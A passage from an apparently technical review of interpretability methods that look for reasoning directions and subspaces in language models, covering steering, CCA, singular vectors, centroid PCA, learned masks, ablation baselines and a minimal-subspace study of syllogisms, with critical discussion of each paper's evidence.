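| Mistral 7B | +5.8 | +0.8 | +5.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +5.6 | +0.9 | +2.9 | +5.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

The median gain is 2.2 points. Gains average 7.8 points on the two halves of MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on the other datasets. The absence of losses is weak evidence of a benefit, because α can always be tuned to be small enough to do no harm. The main results also lack a comparison with a random vector of the same length, tuned in the same way.

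The effect of varying α is better evidence. Increasing it raised accuracy on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Decreasing it raised accuracy on the memory half of MMLU-Pro. A vector that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects on the two kinds of question. Negative α also lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues infer from this that the models had partly memorised GSM8K.

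But a direction that tracks the type of text could also have opposite effects. Pushing a model towards its average state on mathematics problems might just make it more likely to write out a calculation. One of Hong and colleagues' examples fits this reading. It asks how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels if a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. The question counts as recall because the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency, yet its activation fell on the reasoning side. Hong and colleagues call this overthinking, but a direction for physics vocabulary and algebraic symbols would put the question on the same side.

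In Nabi's first comparison, between competition mathematics problems and PopQA, prompt length alone predicted a prompt's group with 96.5 per cent accuracy. Matching the lengths in a larger dataset reduced this to 64.8 per cent, but the groups' vocabulary still differed greatly. The mean-difference direction already had an AUC of about 0.99 in the earliest layers, where the model has done very little processing. Nabi suggests that the direction reflects surface form at that depth.

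The direction can also change with further training. Nabi compared the small Qwen model with a version that other developers had trained on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The cosine between the old and new mean-difference directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.453 across layers, with a minimum of 0.173. A direction fitted to the new model still separated the groups perfectly.

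Part of this change may arise because many directions separate the groups equally well. In the original model, the mean-difference and probe directions both separated the groups almost perfectly near layer 15, yet their cosine was only about 0.73. But 0.73 is still far above 0.173, so training probably did move the direction. Anyone who extracts a reasoning direction from one version of a model would need to check it again in the next version.

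### Finding what two descriptions share

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses pairs instead of opposing groups. Suppose row i of a matrix X holds a model's activation on an English proof, and row i of Y holds its activation on the same proof in logical symbols. CCA looks for a direction a in the first set and a direction b in the second that maximise

corr(Xa, Yb) = aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a · bᵀΣ_YY b)

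where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices within each set and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. Each further pair of directions maximises the same quantity while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. CCA keeps what varies from proof to proof in both versions. It discards what varies in only one version and what is the same in every proof, such as the general difference between English and symbols. The size of the variation does not matter, so a faint signal can rank first if the two versions agree on it.

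CCA overfits easily. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated random data and 200 dimensions on each side, the best directions correlate at about 0.8, so the correlation has to be measured on new pairs.

In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei ran five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on ready-made texts in English and in symbols. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each proof, used ordinary PCA to keep 98 per cent of the variance, and then applied CCA. The 32 best directions on the English side became the subspace. While the model wrote its own solution to a new problem, they strengthened whatever part of its activation already lay there:

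h → h + λ‖h‖ · UUᵀh / ‖UUᵀh‖

The added vector is λ times as long as h. The layer and λ were chosen from up to 56 combinations based on accuracy on a development set.

Steering raised accuracy over ordinary step-by-step prompting in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 11.0 points and by 4.3 on average. Some of these gains amount to only a few questions. The smallest gain on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written in everyday English, was 2.5 points, or five of its 203 test questions. In 11 of the 20 combinations, including three worked examples in the prompt produced higher accuracy than steering.

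Two further experiments suggest that the choice of directions matters. With Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA, a set of deductions about invented categories, pushing along random directions gave no consistent gain, and negative λ sharply reduced accuracy. The subspace from PrOntoQA-style proofs also raised accuracy on LogiQA 2.0, drawn from Chinese civil service exams, by 2.6 to 4.4 points across two models and two question formats. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, barely changed, going from 65.2 to 65.0 per cent.

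It is less clear that the subspace contains logic, because two versions of a proof also share their subject matter. The tokens with the largest share of their activation in the subspace were names and category words, while words such as "not" and "every" had a smaller share. The two versions can also share the answer, as on FOLIO, where both ended with the same English sentence stating whether the hypothesis was true, false or uncertain.

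FOLIO also has no reference proofs, so Fang, Thai and Lei paired only the premises, hypothesis and answer. Steering still improved accuracy on FOLIO by 5.1 points on average, more than the overall average of 4.3, so the method does not need matching steps of inference to improve accuracy. CCA on pairs of texts that share a subject but involve no inference would help show whether logic contributes anything.

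The gains may also come partly from shorter solutions. On PrOntoQA, steering cut almost ten lines on average from solutions that had been wrong and added about two lines to correct ones. In one example, the unsteered model keeps repeating that it cannot conclude anything, then gives the wrong answer. Since an answer that does not appear within 1,024 tokens counts as wrong, steering that breaks such loops could raise accuracy without improving any single inference.

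### Singular vectors of a weight matrix

A subspace can also come from the model's weights alone. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ

where the vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, the uᵢ are perpendicular directions in the output, and the σᵢ are non-negative numbers in descending order. An activation along vᵢ affects the output with strength σᵢ. Keeping the first few vᵢ keeps what W reads most strongly, and keeping the last few keeps what W almost ignores. The method averages nothing away because it uses no activations.

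Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, apply this to the unembedding, which they argue passes on meaning and filters out the reasoning behind it. They call the directions with large σᵢ the semantic subspace and the about 5 per cent of directions with the smallest σᵢ the reasoning subspace.

This definition uses neither a reasoning task nor any text. Even a model with random weights would have a "reasoning subspace", because it too has directions that its unembedding reads least. The argument also assumes that anything the model does not express must be reasoning, but the attention signal that Cancedda found in Llama 2's least-read directions is used in almost everything the model does. Conversely, a conclusion that the model is about to state would fall largely in the semantic subspace.

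Hu and colleagues test the subspace by training an MLP to detect wrong answers from the final layer's activations projected onto it. Across two models and four question-answering datasets, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93. In the four settings where they compared it with alternatives, their subspace gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.89, while randomly chosen singular vectors gave 0.60 to 0.76. This is good evidence that the projection helps predict whether an answer is correct.

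The questions, however, mostly concern facts, and one of the datasets, TriviaQA, supplies part of the factual-recall group in Nabi's experiments. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding use the residual stream, so a component that the unembedding does not use can hardly affect the next token at that point, however much information it carries about the answer. Hu and colleagues confirm that the model's chosen tokens keep their top ranks when this component is removed.

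### Averaging a concept over several formats

With more than two classes, the average activations can differ along several directions, and centroid PCA finds the main ones. Let μ_c be the centroid (average activation) of class c, and let μ be the average of all C centroids. The differences μ_c − μ form the rows of a matrix M. The columns of U are the k eigenvectors of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalues, the directions along which the centroids vary most. C centroids can differ in at most C − 1 dimensions, so with two classes the method gives the difference-of-means direction.

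Yuan and Su used this method to separate reasoning concepts from the form in which they appear. The benchmark described earlier, with 18 concepts in six forms, contains 324 stimuli. Suppose each activation is the sum of a concept part, a form part and noise:

h = μ + a_c + b_f + e

Because every concept appears equally often in every form, each centroid contains the same average of the b_f, and subtracting μ removes this average and leaves the concept parts. Yuan and Su kept ten directions in each of five models, using the activation at the last token.

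To see what the projection changed, they measured the distance between every pair of stimuli and correlated the ranking of these distances with each of two templates. The concept template assigns 0 to pairs with the same concept and 1 to all other pairs, and the form template does the same for form. The "before" columns give the highest correlation in any layer.

| Model | Concept, before | Concept, after | Form, before | Form, after |
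|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.100 | 0.317 | 0.430 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 | 0.357 | 0.501 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.367 | 0.485 | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.366 | 0.529 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.368 | 0.525 | 0.015 |

Only 5.3 per cent of pairs share a concept, so even a perfect grouping by concept would give a correlation of about 0.39, and values near 0.37 are therefore high. After projection, four of the five models are close to that limit, and form has almost no influence.

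But the subspace was built and tested on the same 324 stimuli. In high dimensions, centroid PCA can make even arbitrary groups look distinct. If 324 random vectors with 4,096 entries are divided at random into 18 groups, each vector contributes to its own group's average, so its projection onto that average is about 24 per cent of its length, compared with less than 2 per cent for another group's average. Real activations vary in fewer dimensions, which weakens the effect. Repeating the procedure with shuffled concept labels would show how much of it remains.

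The small rank is also partly due to the number of concepts tested, since 18 concepts allow at most 17 dimensions. Yuan and Su conclude that the relevant structure has only five to ten dimensions because the concept correlation hardly rises beyond eight to ten. A benchmark with hundreds of concepts might need many more.

### What the patching score rewards

To test whether the model uses the subspace, Yuan and Su ran it on a concept in one form, the target, and inserted part of its activation on the same concept in another form, the source:

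h_patched = h_target + UUᵀ(h_source − h_target)

They then compared the ten most likely next tokens with those from the unaltered target run. The score is the share of the original ten that remain. Random directions scored about 99 per cent. The other scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Concept subspace | 95% interval for concept subspace | Ordinary PCA, 10 directions | Full replacement |
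|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 90.4 | 82–89 | 64.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.2 | 87–90 | 59.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 87–90 | 63.2 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.5 | 91–94 | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 89–92 | 64.1 | 46.5 |

Yuan and Su explain the order by the information each set of directions contains. Random directions contain almost none, so replacing them has almost no effect. The concept directions contain information that is compatible across forms, so the model can continue as before when they are replaced. Ordinary PCA directions mostly capture form, and inserting the wrong form disrupts the output. Full replacement disrupts it most. Yuan and Su conclude that the concept subspace is causally sufficient for reasoning across forms.

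The size of the change could produce the same order. The score measures how well the patch preserves the original output, so a patch that does nothing gets 100 per cent. In the additive model above, source and target share the concept part a_c, which cancels in h_source − h_target. If the subspace contained only concept information, the patch would change nothing except for noise. The better the subspace isolates the concept, the less the patch changes and the higher it scores, whether or not the model uses the concept.

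Patching along random directions changes the activation little because ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space capture only about 5 per cent of the length of an average difference vector. Ordinary PCA selects the directions along which the stimuli vary most. Here those directions mainly reflect form, so source and target are far apart along them. Full replacement changes the whole vector. Comparing patches of equal length could distinguish this explanation from Yuan and Su's.

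Even if the changes were equal in size, the score would not show that the subspace is sufficient for reasoning, because the patched run keeps the target's own activation outside the subspace. A sufficiency test would replace that part with a reference value. Each stimulus also states its own conclusion by design, so after "Therefore the ground is wet" the model has nothing left to infer, and the next token only shows how it would continue the text.

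The same problem affects another of their findings. Replacing the full activation with one from English prose preserved 65 to 73 per cent of the top tokens in mathematical notation but only 16 to 22 per cent in Python. Yuan and Su interpret this as a divide between statements and procedures. The gap may also arise because a finished Python function and a finished English sentence are usually followed by different tokens.

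All five estimates in the table lie above the upper end of their intervals, although an interval from resampling the same scores should normally contain their average. The estimates and intervals may come from different selections of the data. Elsewhere, the paper reports Mistral-7B's 95.5 per cent as the result for the best layer and the English-to-mathematics pair alone.

### Ablation, new concepts and other models

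Removing the ten concept directions did change the models' predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without them was 0.05 to 0.43, where zero means the two probability distributions are identical. Yuan and Su take this as evidence that the patch was not a null intervention. But ablation removes the whole component along these directions, while the patch changes only the part that differs between source and target. Removing five directions that track form had a larger effect, with divergences of 0.70 to 2.02. Yuan and Su do not report a divergence for random directions, so it is unclear whether 0.05 is more than removing any ten directions would produce.

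A better test of the subspace itself is whether it works for concepts that weren't used to build it. Yuan and Su set aside K concepts, built the subspace from the rest and then classified the K concepts. They compare the results with a chance level of 5.6 per cent (one in 18), but if the classifier chooses only among the K concepts, as their description suggests, the chance level is one in K.

| K | Guessing (%) | GPT-2 XL (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
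|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 33.7 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 29.1 | 35.6 | 33.2 |

Accuracy is still above chance, and clearly above it for six or nine concepts, but the subspace loses much of what distinguishes new concepts. With Mistral-7B's full activations, a classifier picked the right concept out of 18 in 60 per cent of cases. After projection onto a subspace built from other concepts, it picked the right one out of three in only 45 per cent.

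The projection does better when judged by the distances between stimuli. For nine new concepts, these distances had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.33 with the concept template, which is 53 to 62 per cent of the maximum possible value of about 0.53. The full activations of the same three models reached 26 to 52 per cent of the maximum on all 18 concepts. The projection therefore seems to reduce the influence of form on new concepts too, even though it discards much of the information that identifies them.

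Yuan and Su also compared the subspaces of different models. They measured the distances between the 18 concept centroids in each model and correlated them across models. The correlations were 0.93 for the two Qwen models and 0.77 to 0.89 for models from different families. CCA gave similar values, 0.92 for the Qwen models and 0.79 to 0.90 across families. They interpret this agreement as a universal geometry of reasoning.

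The models seem to arrange these 18 concepts in similar ways, but some of the similarity may arise because they were all given the same 324 texts. For example, four of the concepts are arithmetical, and their stimuli share digits and operators that the logic stimuli mostly lack, so any representation that reflects vocabulary would place the four near one another. Comparing the models' centroid distances with distances computed from word counts would show how much of the agreement comes from the texts' vocabulary.

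## Keeping or removing a subspace with a mask

The formulas in the previous section compute a subspace from activations or weights alone. An experimenter can also choose a subspace by its effect on the output, searching for the smallest part of the activation that is enough for the model to give its usual answers. A mask is the rule that separates the part to keep from the part to replace.

### Retention and ablation

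Retention, which keeps only the candidate, is the test for sufficiency described earlier, and ablation, which removes only the candidate, is the test for necessity. Both also work on coordinates. Suppose m is a mask with 1 for each candidate coordinate and 0 for the others, and r is a vector of replacement values. Then

retention: h → m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ r

ablation: h → (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ r

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a subspace, UUᵀ takes the place of m.

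The two tests can give sets of different sizes. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) applied both to a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, counting MLP neurons and attention-head channels instead of directions in the stream. Removing 13 of these components eliminated a prediction, but 8 were enough to produce it with all the others at that token position set to zero. Eight random components did not reproduce the prediction in any of 115 cases.

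Both tests intervene at a particular layer. If an experimenter applies retention at layer 22, the earlier layers have already run on the full activation. A small sufficient subspace at layer 22 shows that the later layers need only a small part of the activation, but it doesn't show how much of it the earlier layers used.

### Learning which coordinates to keep

A stream with 4,096 coordinates has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible masks. Gradient descent could search them efficiently if the switches were continuous, but a switch that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solves this problem with a random switch called the hard-concrete gate, designed to remove weights from a network during training.

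Each gate has one adjustable number, log α. At every training step, the computer draws a random u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

where σ is the same function as in logistic regression and β, often 0.5, controls how sharply the gate switches. The variable s lies strictly between 0 and 1. Stretching it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cutting off the ends lets z be exactly 0 or exactly 1, while values in between still provide a gradient. At log α = 0, the gate is fully closed 23 per cent of the time, fully open 23 per cent and partly open otherwise.

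The chance that a gate is at least partly open is σ(log α + 1.2) for β = 0.5. Adding these chances over all gates gives the expected number of open gates, which serves as the penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σⱼ σ(log αⱼ + 1.2)

A larger λ closes more gates. After training, the experimenter drops the randomness and sets each gate to min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1)), which is exactly zero when log α is below about −2.4.

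De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, applied these gates to a frozen LSTM language model (an older type of network) with 1,300 hidden units. They learned a mask that selected which units to overwrite, along with the new values, to make the model prefer a plural verb where it had preferred a singular one, or the reverse. This succeeded in 88.8 per cent of cases when they overwrote five units at the subject of the sentence, and in 99.3 per cent when they overwrote an average of 3.3 units at every word.

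Across 25 repeats of the every-word search, three units appeared in every run, and three others appeared in 32 to 56 per cent of runs. Like the overlaps that Xu and colleagues found, this suggests that a few units are preferred and that others can partly substitute for them. De Cao and colleagues also added a penalty on changes to the model's other predictions, which reduced those changes, measured as a divergence, from 0.208 to 0.075. The result is therefore selective partly because they optimised for selectivity.

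A learned mask can also isolate a part of a model that performs a task better than the whole model does. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small models to translate English into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. When such phrases modified indirect objects, the full model translated 47.0 per cent of sentences correctly. They then trained a pruning mask on some of these sentences and tested it on others, and the remaining part of the network translated 91.4 per cent correctly. A part can therefore be sufficient for a task that the whole model often fails, so sufficiency alone does not show how the whole model works.

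One way to reduce this risk is to train the mask to reproduce the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, instead of the correct answers. Another is to invert the mask and check that ablation has the expected effect. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) did this with a small model trained on two arithmetic tasks that share one intermediate value. Removing the neurons that compute the shared value ruined performance on both tasks, while removing those for a value that only one task needs ruined performance on that task and preserved some on the other.

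### What to put in place of the removed part

Three replacement values are common. Zero ablation sets the removed part to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resampling replaces it with its value on another randomly chosen input.

Suppose a direction has the value 6 on valid arguments and 4 on invalid ones, and later layers treat values above 5 as valid. Replacing the value with zero makes every argument look invalid. Replacing it with the mean, 5, puts every argument on the boundary. Resampling replaces each argument's value with that of another argument chosen at random. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, all three methods may reduce accuracy to about 50 per cent, but only the mean leaves the later layers without evidence for either answer.

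*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a value can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one or produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that harms the model least. Like zero, the mean or a resampled value, this constant contains no information about the input, so any extra damage from those replacements must come from spoofing.

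They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with a name. For the median attention head or MLP block, the least harmful constant caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. Between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the choice of replacement value.

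The choice between zero and mean ablation also affects how large a sufficient set appears. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation to perform well. The size also depends on which inputs are averaged. A mean over the task's own prompts contains whatever they share, such as the instruction to answer with 1 or 2, so the retained subspace only has to supply the answer. If the mean comes from unrelated text, the subspace also has to supply this shared information.

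### The minimal viable subspace method

Kean and Boix-Adsera learn the directions themselves, so the search doesn't depend on the coordinate axes. Their minimal viable subspace (MVS) is the lowest-rank subspace they can find that preserves performance on a task. At a chosen layer, they replace every token's activation h with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average activation over neutral text that appears in none of their tasks. The only information about the prompt that reaches the remaining layers is its length and k numbers per token, where k is the subspace's rank.

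With the model frozen, they adjust U to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered models' predictions for the first token of the answer. The columns of U must stay perpendicular and of length one, which ordinary gradient descent would not ensure, so they adjust an unconstrained matrix V and compute U from it at each step with a QR decomposition, a standard way of turning a set of vectors into perpendicular ones. They fix k rather than penalise rank, run 1,600 steps with 16 prompts each, and repeat the search for other values of k.

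Choosing a rank-2 subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream involves 8,188 adjustable numbers, so the search is far more flexible than choosing two coordinates. For the ablation test, Kean and Boix-Adsera reuse the subspace they found by retention, without optimising it again. This makes ablation a more independent test, because the subspace was not optimised for the damage its removal causes.

They ran the search at 15 depths in each of two models, Qwen3-8B (36 layers) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers). Both models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

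### The syllogisms and the control tasks

Each problem contains a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model must answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it does not. Problems with a rule "if A then B" have four basic forms.

| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | yes |
| not A | not B | no |
| B | A | no |
| not B | not A | yes |

Kean and Boix-Adsera also use each form with the rule "if A then not B", which makes eight forms. They combine these with 14 families of sentence template, 48 sets of content and two vocabularies, one English and one invented. They removed 32 flawed items, leaving 10,720.

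The design rules out counting negations as a shortcut for judging validity. With the rule "if A then B", one valid and one invalid form contain no negations, and the other two, also one valid and one invalid, contain two each. With "if A then not B", all four forms contain two.

Three held-out sets of 256 problems test whether a subspace generalises. One has new content in familiar templates, one has three template families absent from the search, and one has invented words. The control tasks differ in what the model has to do and in the form of the answer.

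| Control task | What the model has to do | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word recall | Say which of two words was in a list | One of two options |
| Factual questions | Pick the right answer, mostly from MMLU, an exam benchmark | One of two options |
| Stroop | Name the ink colour of a colour word | One of two options |
| Multi-source interference | Find the odd one out among three digits | One of two options |
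| Raven matrices | Complete a pattern of digits | One of two options |
| Multiplication | Multiply two one-digit numbers | A number |
| Language | Say whether a text is English or nonsense | Yes or no |
| PrOntoQA | Say whether a statement follows from rules about invented categories | True or false |

### Removing two dimensions, or keeping only two

The rank needed for syllogisms generally fell with depth. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. The accuracies below are averages over the two models.

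| Held-out set | Intact | Subspace removed | Only subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| New template families | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Invented words | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

Guessing between labels 1 and 2 would give an accuracy of 0.50. Any other output counts as wrong, so an accuracy of 0.51 after ablation suggests that the models still answered in the right format but could no longer identify the correct label.

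The control tasks showed the opposite pattern. Removing the subspace left performance on factual knowledge, word recall, the Stroop task and multiplication largely intact, while keeping only the subspace reduced performance to chance or below. When Kean and Boix-Adsera also had the models continue Wikipedia passages, removing the subspace barely changed their next-token predictions, but keeping only the subspace changed them greatly.

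The exception was PrOntoQA, where both interventions lowered accuracy. The task requires up to three steps of deduction, and its false statements include the same fallacy as "B, therefore A". The simplest interpretation is that solving it uses the syllogism subspace along with something outside it. But the evidence from Qwen is limited because the intact model scored only 0.736, so its accuracy could not fall far before reaching chance.

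The factual questions might include another exception. Three of their 59 sources are about logic, and Kean and Boix-Adsera kept these out of the search as a demanding test of generalisation. But the main score averages all 59, so it would fall by only about 2.5 points even if accuracy on those three dropped from perfect to chance. Separate scores for those three sources would show whether the subspace matters for logic in other formats.

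### Whether the subspace holds an inference or its verdict

Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that they have found specialised machinery necessary and sufficient for logical inference. A simpler explanation is that the subspace carries an answer already computed by earlier layers. A yes-or-no answer needs only one dimension, however complex the computation that produced it. Keeping that answer would preserve accuracy, and deleting it would reduce accuracy to chance even if the computation that produced it still worked.

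The depth at which the small subspaces appear supports this explanation. Validity depends on whether the second premise concerns A or B and whether it affirms or denies it. No weighted sum of these two facts predicts validity, so the model has to combine them nonlinearly. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained linear probes for both facts and for validity. In Qwen, the probes were nearly perfect by layer 21, one layer before the subspace the paper highlights, so the model had already combined the facts by then.

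The fall in rank with depth also fits this account. Early in the network, the residual stream still has to carry the premises, which takes many dimensions. Once the model has reached a verdict, the stream only has to carry the verdict. Any task with two possible answers should show a similar fall, whether or not it involves logic. Success with invented words is also consistent with this account, since a correct verdict looks the same whether the words are invented or real.

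The evidence from Gemma is less clear. Decoding became nearly perfect only at layer 24, three layers after the rank-1 subspace appeared. That subspace might hold the four argument forms at different points on a line, and later layers would then convert these positions into a verdict. The parts of the answer might also still be spread across tokens, because retention keeps one number at every token. A plot of a rank-2 subspace at about this depth shows clusters for the argument forms, whereas the plot for Qwen separates valid from invalid. Gemma's subspace may therefore carry some of the information used in the inference.

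Kean and Boix-Adsera also tested whether the subspace only stores which label to print. They gave the models the same factual questions with the answers labelled 1 and 2 or A and B. Without any intervention, accuracy was nearly the same in both formats (0.805 and 0.799 in Qwen, 0.851 and 0.857 in Gemma). Ablating the subspace at layer 22 in Qwen and layer 21 in Gemma left factual accuracy largely intact even with the labels 1 and 2, so the models do not generally need these subspaces to print those labels.

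The subspace from the last layer examined in Qwen works as such a channel. Removing it reduced accuracy on the factual questions to 0 per cent when the labels were 1 and 2. Random guessing between the two labels would give 50 per cent, so the model must have either stopped printing them or consistently picked the wrong one. Removing the subspace from the last layer examined in Gemma reduced accuracy in every format, though by different amounts. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma may have a more abstract output channel that several formats share.

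The label control rules out the possibility that the subspace at the middle layers is a channel for printing the label, but the subspace could still carry a verdict of "valid" that the model has not yet turned into a 1. The results might also fit a more general yes-or-no signal, because the tasks that Kean and Boix-Adsera list as spared by ablation ask for one of two options or a number, while PrOntoQA, which ablation did affect, asks for a judgement of true or false.

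In deeper layers of Qwen, the syllogism subspace may gradually shift from encoding a specific verdict to encoding a general one. When Kean and Boix-Adsera kept only this rank-2 subspace, the language task, which is also a yes-or-no judgement, first recovered at layer 26, while word recall, a choice between two options, recovered only at layer 30. The subspace may encode validity at layer 22, yes or no at layer 26, and the label 1 or 2 by layer 30, but the experiments did not test this sequence directly.

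A useful control would be to have the model judge factual statements as true or false, using the labels 1 and 2. If ablating the subspace at layer 22 did not reduce accuracy on these statements, the subspace would be unlikely to carry a general yes-or-no signal. Reversing the labels in the syllogism task would show whether the subspace tracks validity or the printed answer. To test whether it carries the verdict or the steps leading to it, the experimenter could copy its values from one argument to another, as in the interchange interventions of the next section.

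### Choosing the layer and the baseline

Kean and Boix-Adsera highlight results from one layer and one rank in each model, picked from a grid of 15 depths and several ranks. The fall from 0.99 to 0.51 is unlikely to be due to chance, since random error on 256 problems is only about three percentage points. The selectivity is less certain, because the highlighted layers are the ones where the subspace looked specific to logic. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that subtracting what several tasks share might produce a selective subspace at every layer, which implies that their present method does not. A later section covers the statistics of choosing from such a grid.

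They do not report what happens when they remove a random subspace of the same rank. That comparison would be worth including, but it is an easy test to pass, because removing two random directions out of 4,096 barely changes a typical activation.

Stricter baselines would use directions that the model relies on. The experimenter could run the same search on word recall or factual questions, then test how much the resulting subspace affects performance on syllogisms. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose a comparison with principal components, since their search starts inside the 2,048 directions along which activations vary most. If a few of those components worked as well, learning new directions would have been unnecessary.

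### One coordinate with 99.98 per cent of the variance

A low-rank search can also fail to find a subspace that exists. In Qwen3-8B, coordinate 2276 of the residual stream becomes extremely large at layer 6 and accounts for 99.98 per cent of the variance around μ from that layer on. More than half of the combined squared size of this coordinate and a second outlier coordinate falls on the first token of the text.

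Such outliers, known as massive activations, occur in many models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and accompany attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), one or two early blocks write these values into the stream and late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3-8B, these values first appear at block 14 of 72, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. This is the seventh layer, which agrees with Kean and Boix-Adsera if they count layers from zero.

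Between layers 6 and 14, their search stalled at a KL divergence near ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is exactly ln 2 when the original model is certain of its answer and the altered model gives the labels 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. This suggests that the search had found directions that make the model output one of the two labels, but not the directions that determine which one.

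The solution was to include the outlier coordinates in the subspace from the start and learn only the remaining directions. At layer 6, fixing one coordinate in this way reduced the divergence from about 0.67 to 0.26, and fixing two reduced it to 0.0034. Fixing four or eight did not help further. The fixed coordinates count towards the reported rank. Gemma-4-12B has no comparable coordinate and did not need this step.

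In later layers, the successful subspaces overlap with the outliers no more than expected by chance. Keeping only these subspaces replaces the outliers with their averages, yet the model still solves the syllogisms. So a coordinate can account for nearly all the variance at a layer and still be unnecessary for a particular task. In Qwen, the outlier would also weaken a simple comparison with principal components, because the first component would be almost entirely coordinate 2276.

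The rank that the search finds is only an upper bound, because a failure at a lower rank may mean either that no subspace of that size is sufficient or that gradient descent missed it. In Gemma, the search found a rank of one, which is the smallest possible, since rank 0 would replace every activation with μ and give the same answer to every prompt of a given length. In Qwen, a single dimension might also be enough.

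### Why other measurements give thousands of dimensions

In an informal experiment, Llama 3 8B needed far more dimensions, 1,886 of its 4,096, to assign a short generated text as high a probability as the unrestricted model did. The experimenter collected the activations from every layer and token of the text, ranked the directions by how strongly the activations extended along them, and restricted the stream to the top n directions in all layers.

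The syllogism subspace has to preserve one choice between two labels, while the Llama subspace had to preserve the probability of a whole text. The Llama experiment also used a single subspace for all layers and ranked directions by size rather than by their effect on the output, so a learned subspace might have needed fewer dimensions. Kean and Boix-Adsera also found that keeping only the syllogism subspace severely disrupted the model's ability to continue a text. The rank of two therefore applies to one decision at one depth and doesn't estimate how many dimensions the model needs to reason or write in general.

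### Neurons that serve one domain

Masks over neurons also separate kinds of task in a similar way. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

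To estimate how much swapping each MLP neuron's activation would change the output, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1 per cent, or about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons per task. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of their combined neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

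Han and colleagues then ablated one task's neurons while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains. The replacement values came from the other prompt in the pair, so they inserted evidence for a wrong answer. Li and Janson call this spoofing. But mean and zero ablation gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on the choice of replacement values.

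In GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that shared vocabulary does not explain the domains. They also controlled for the similarity of the prompts. The form of the answers may still contribute, because Han and colleagues selected neurons at the last token before the answer, and tasks in a domain often have similar answers, such as numbers in arithmetic or word forms in grammar. Some of the shared neurons could therefore help produce a particular type of answer.

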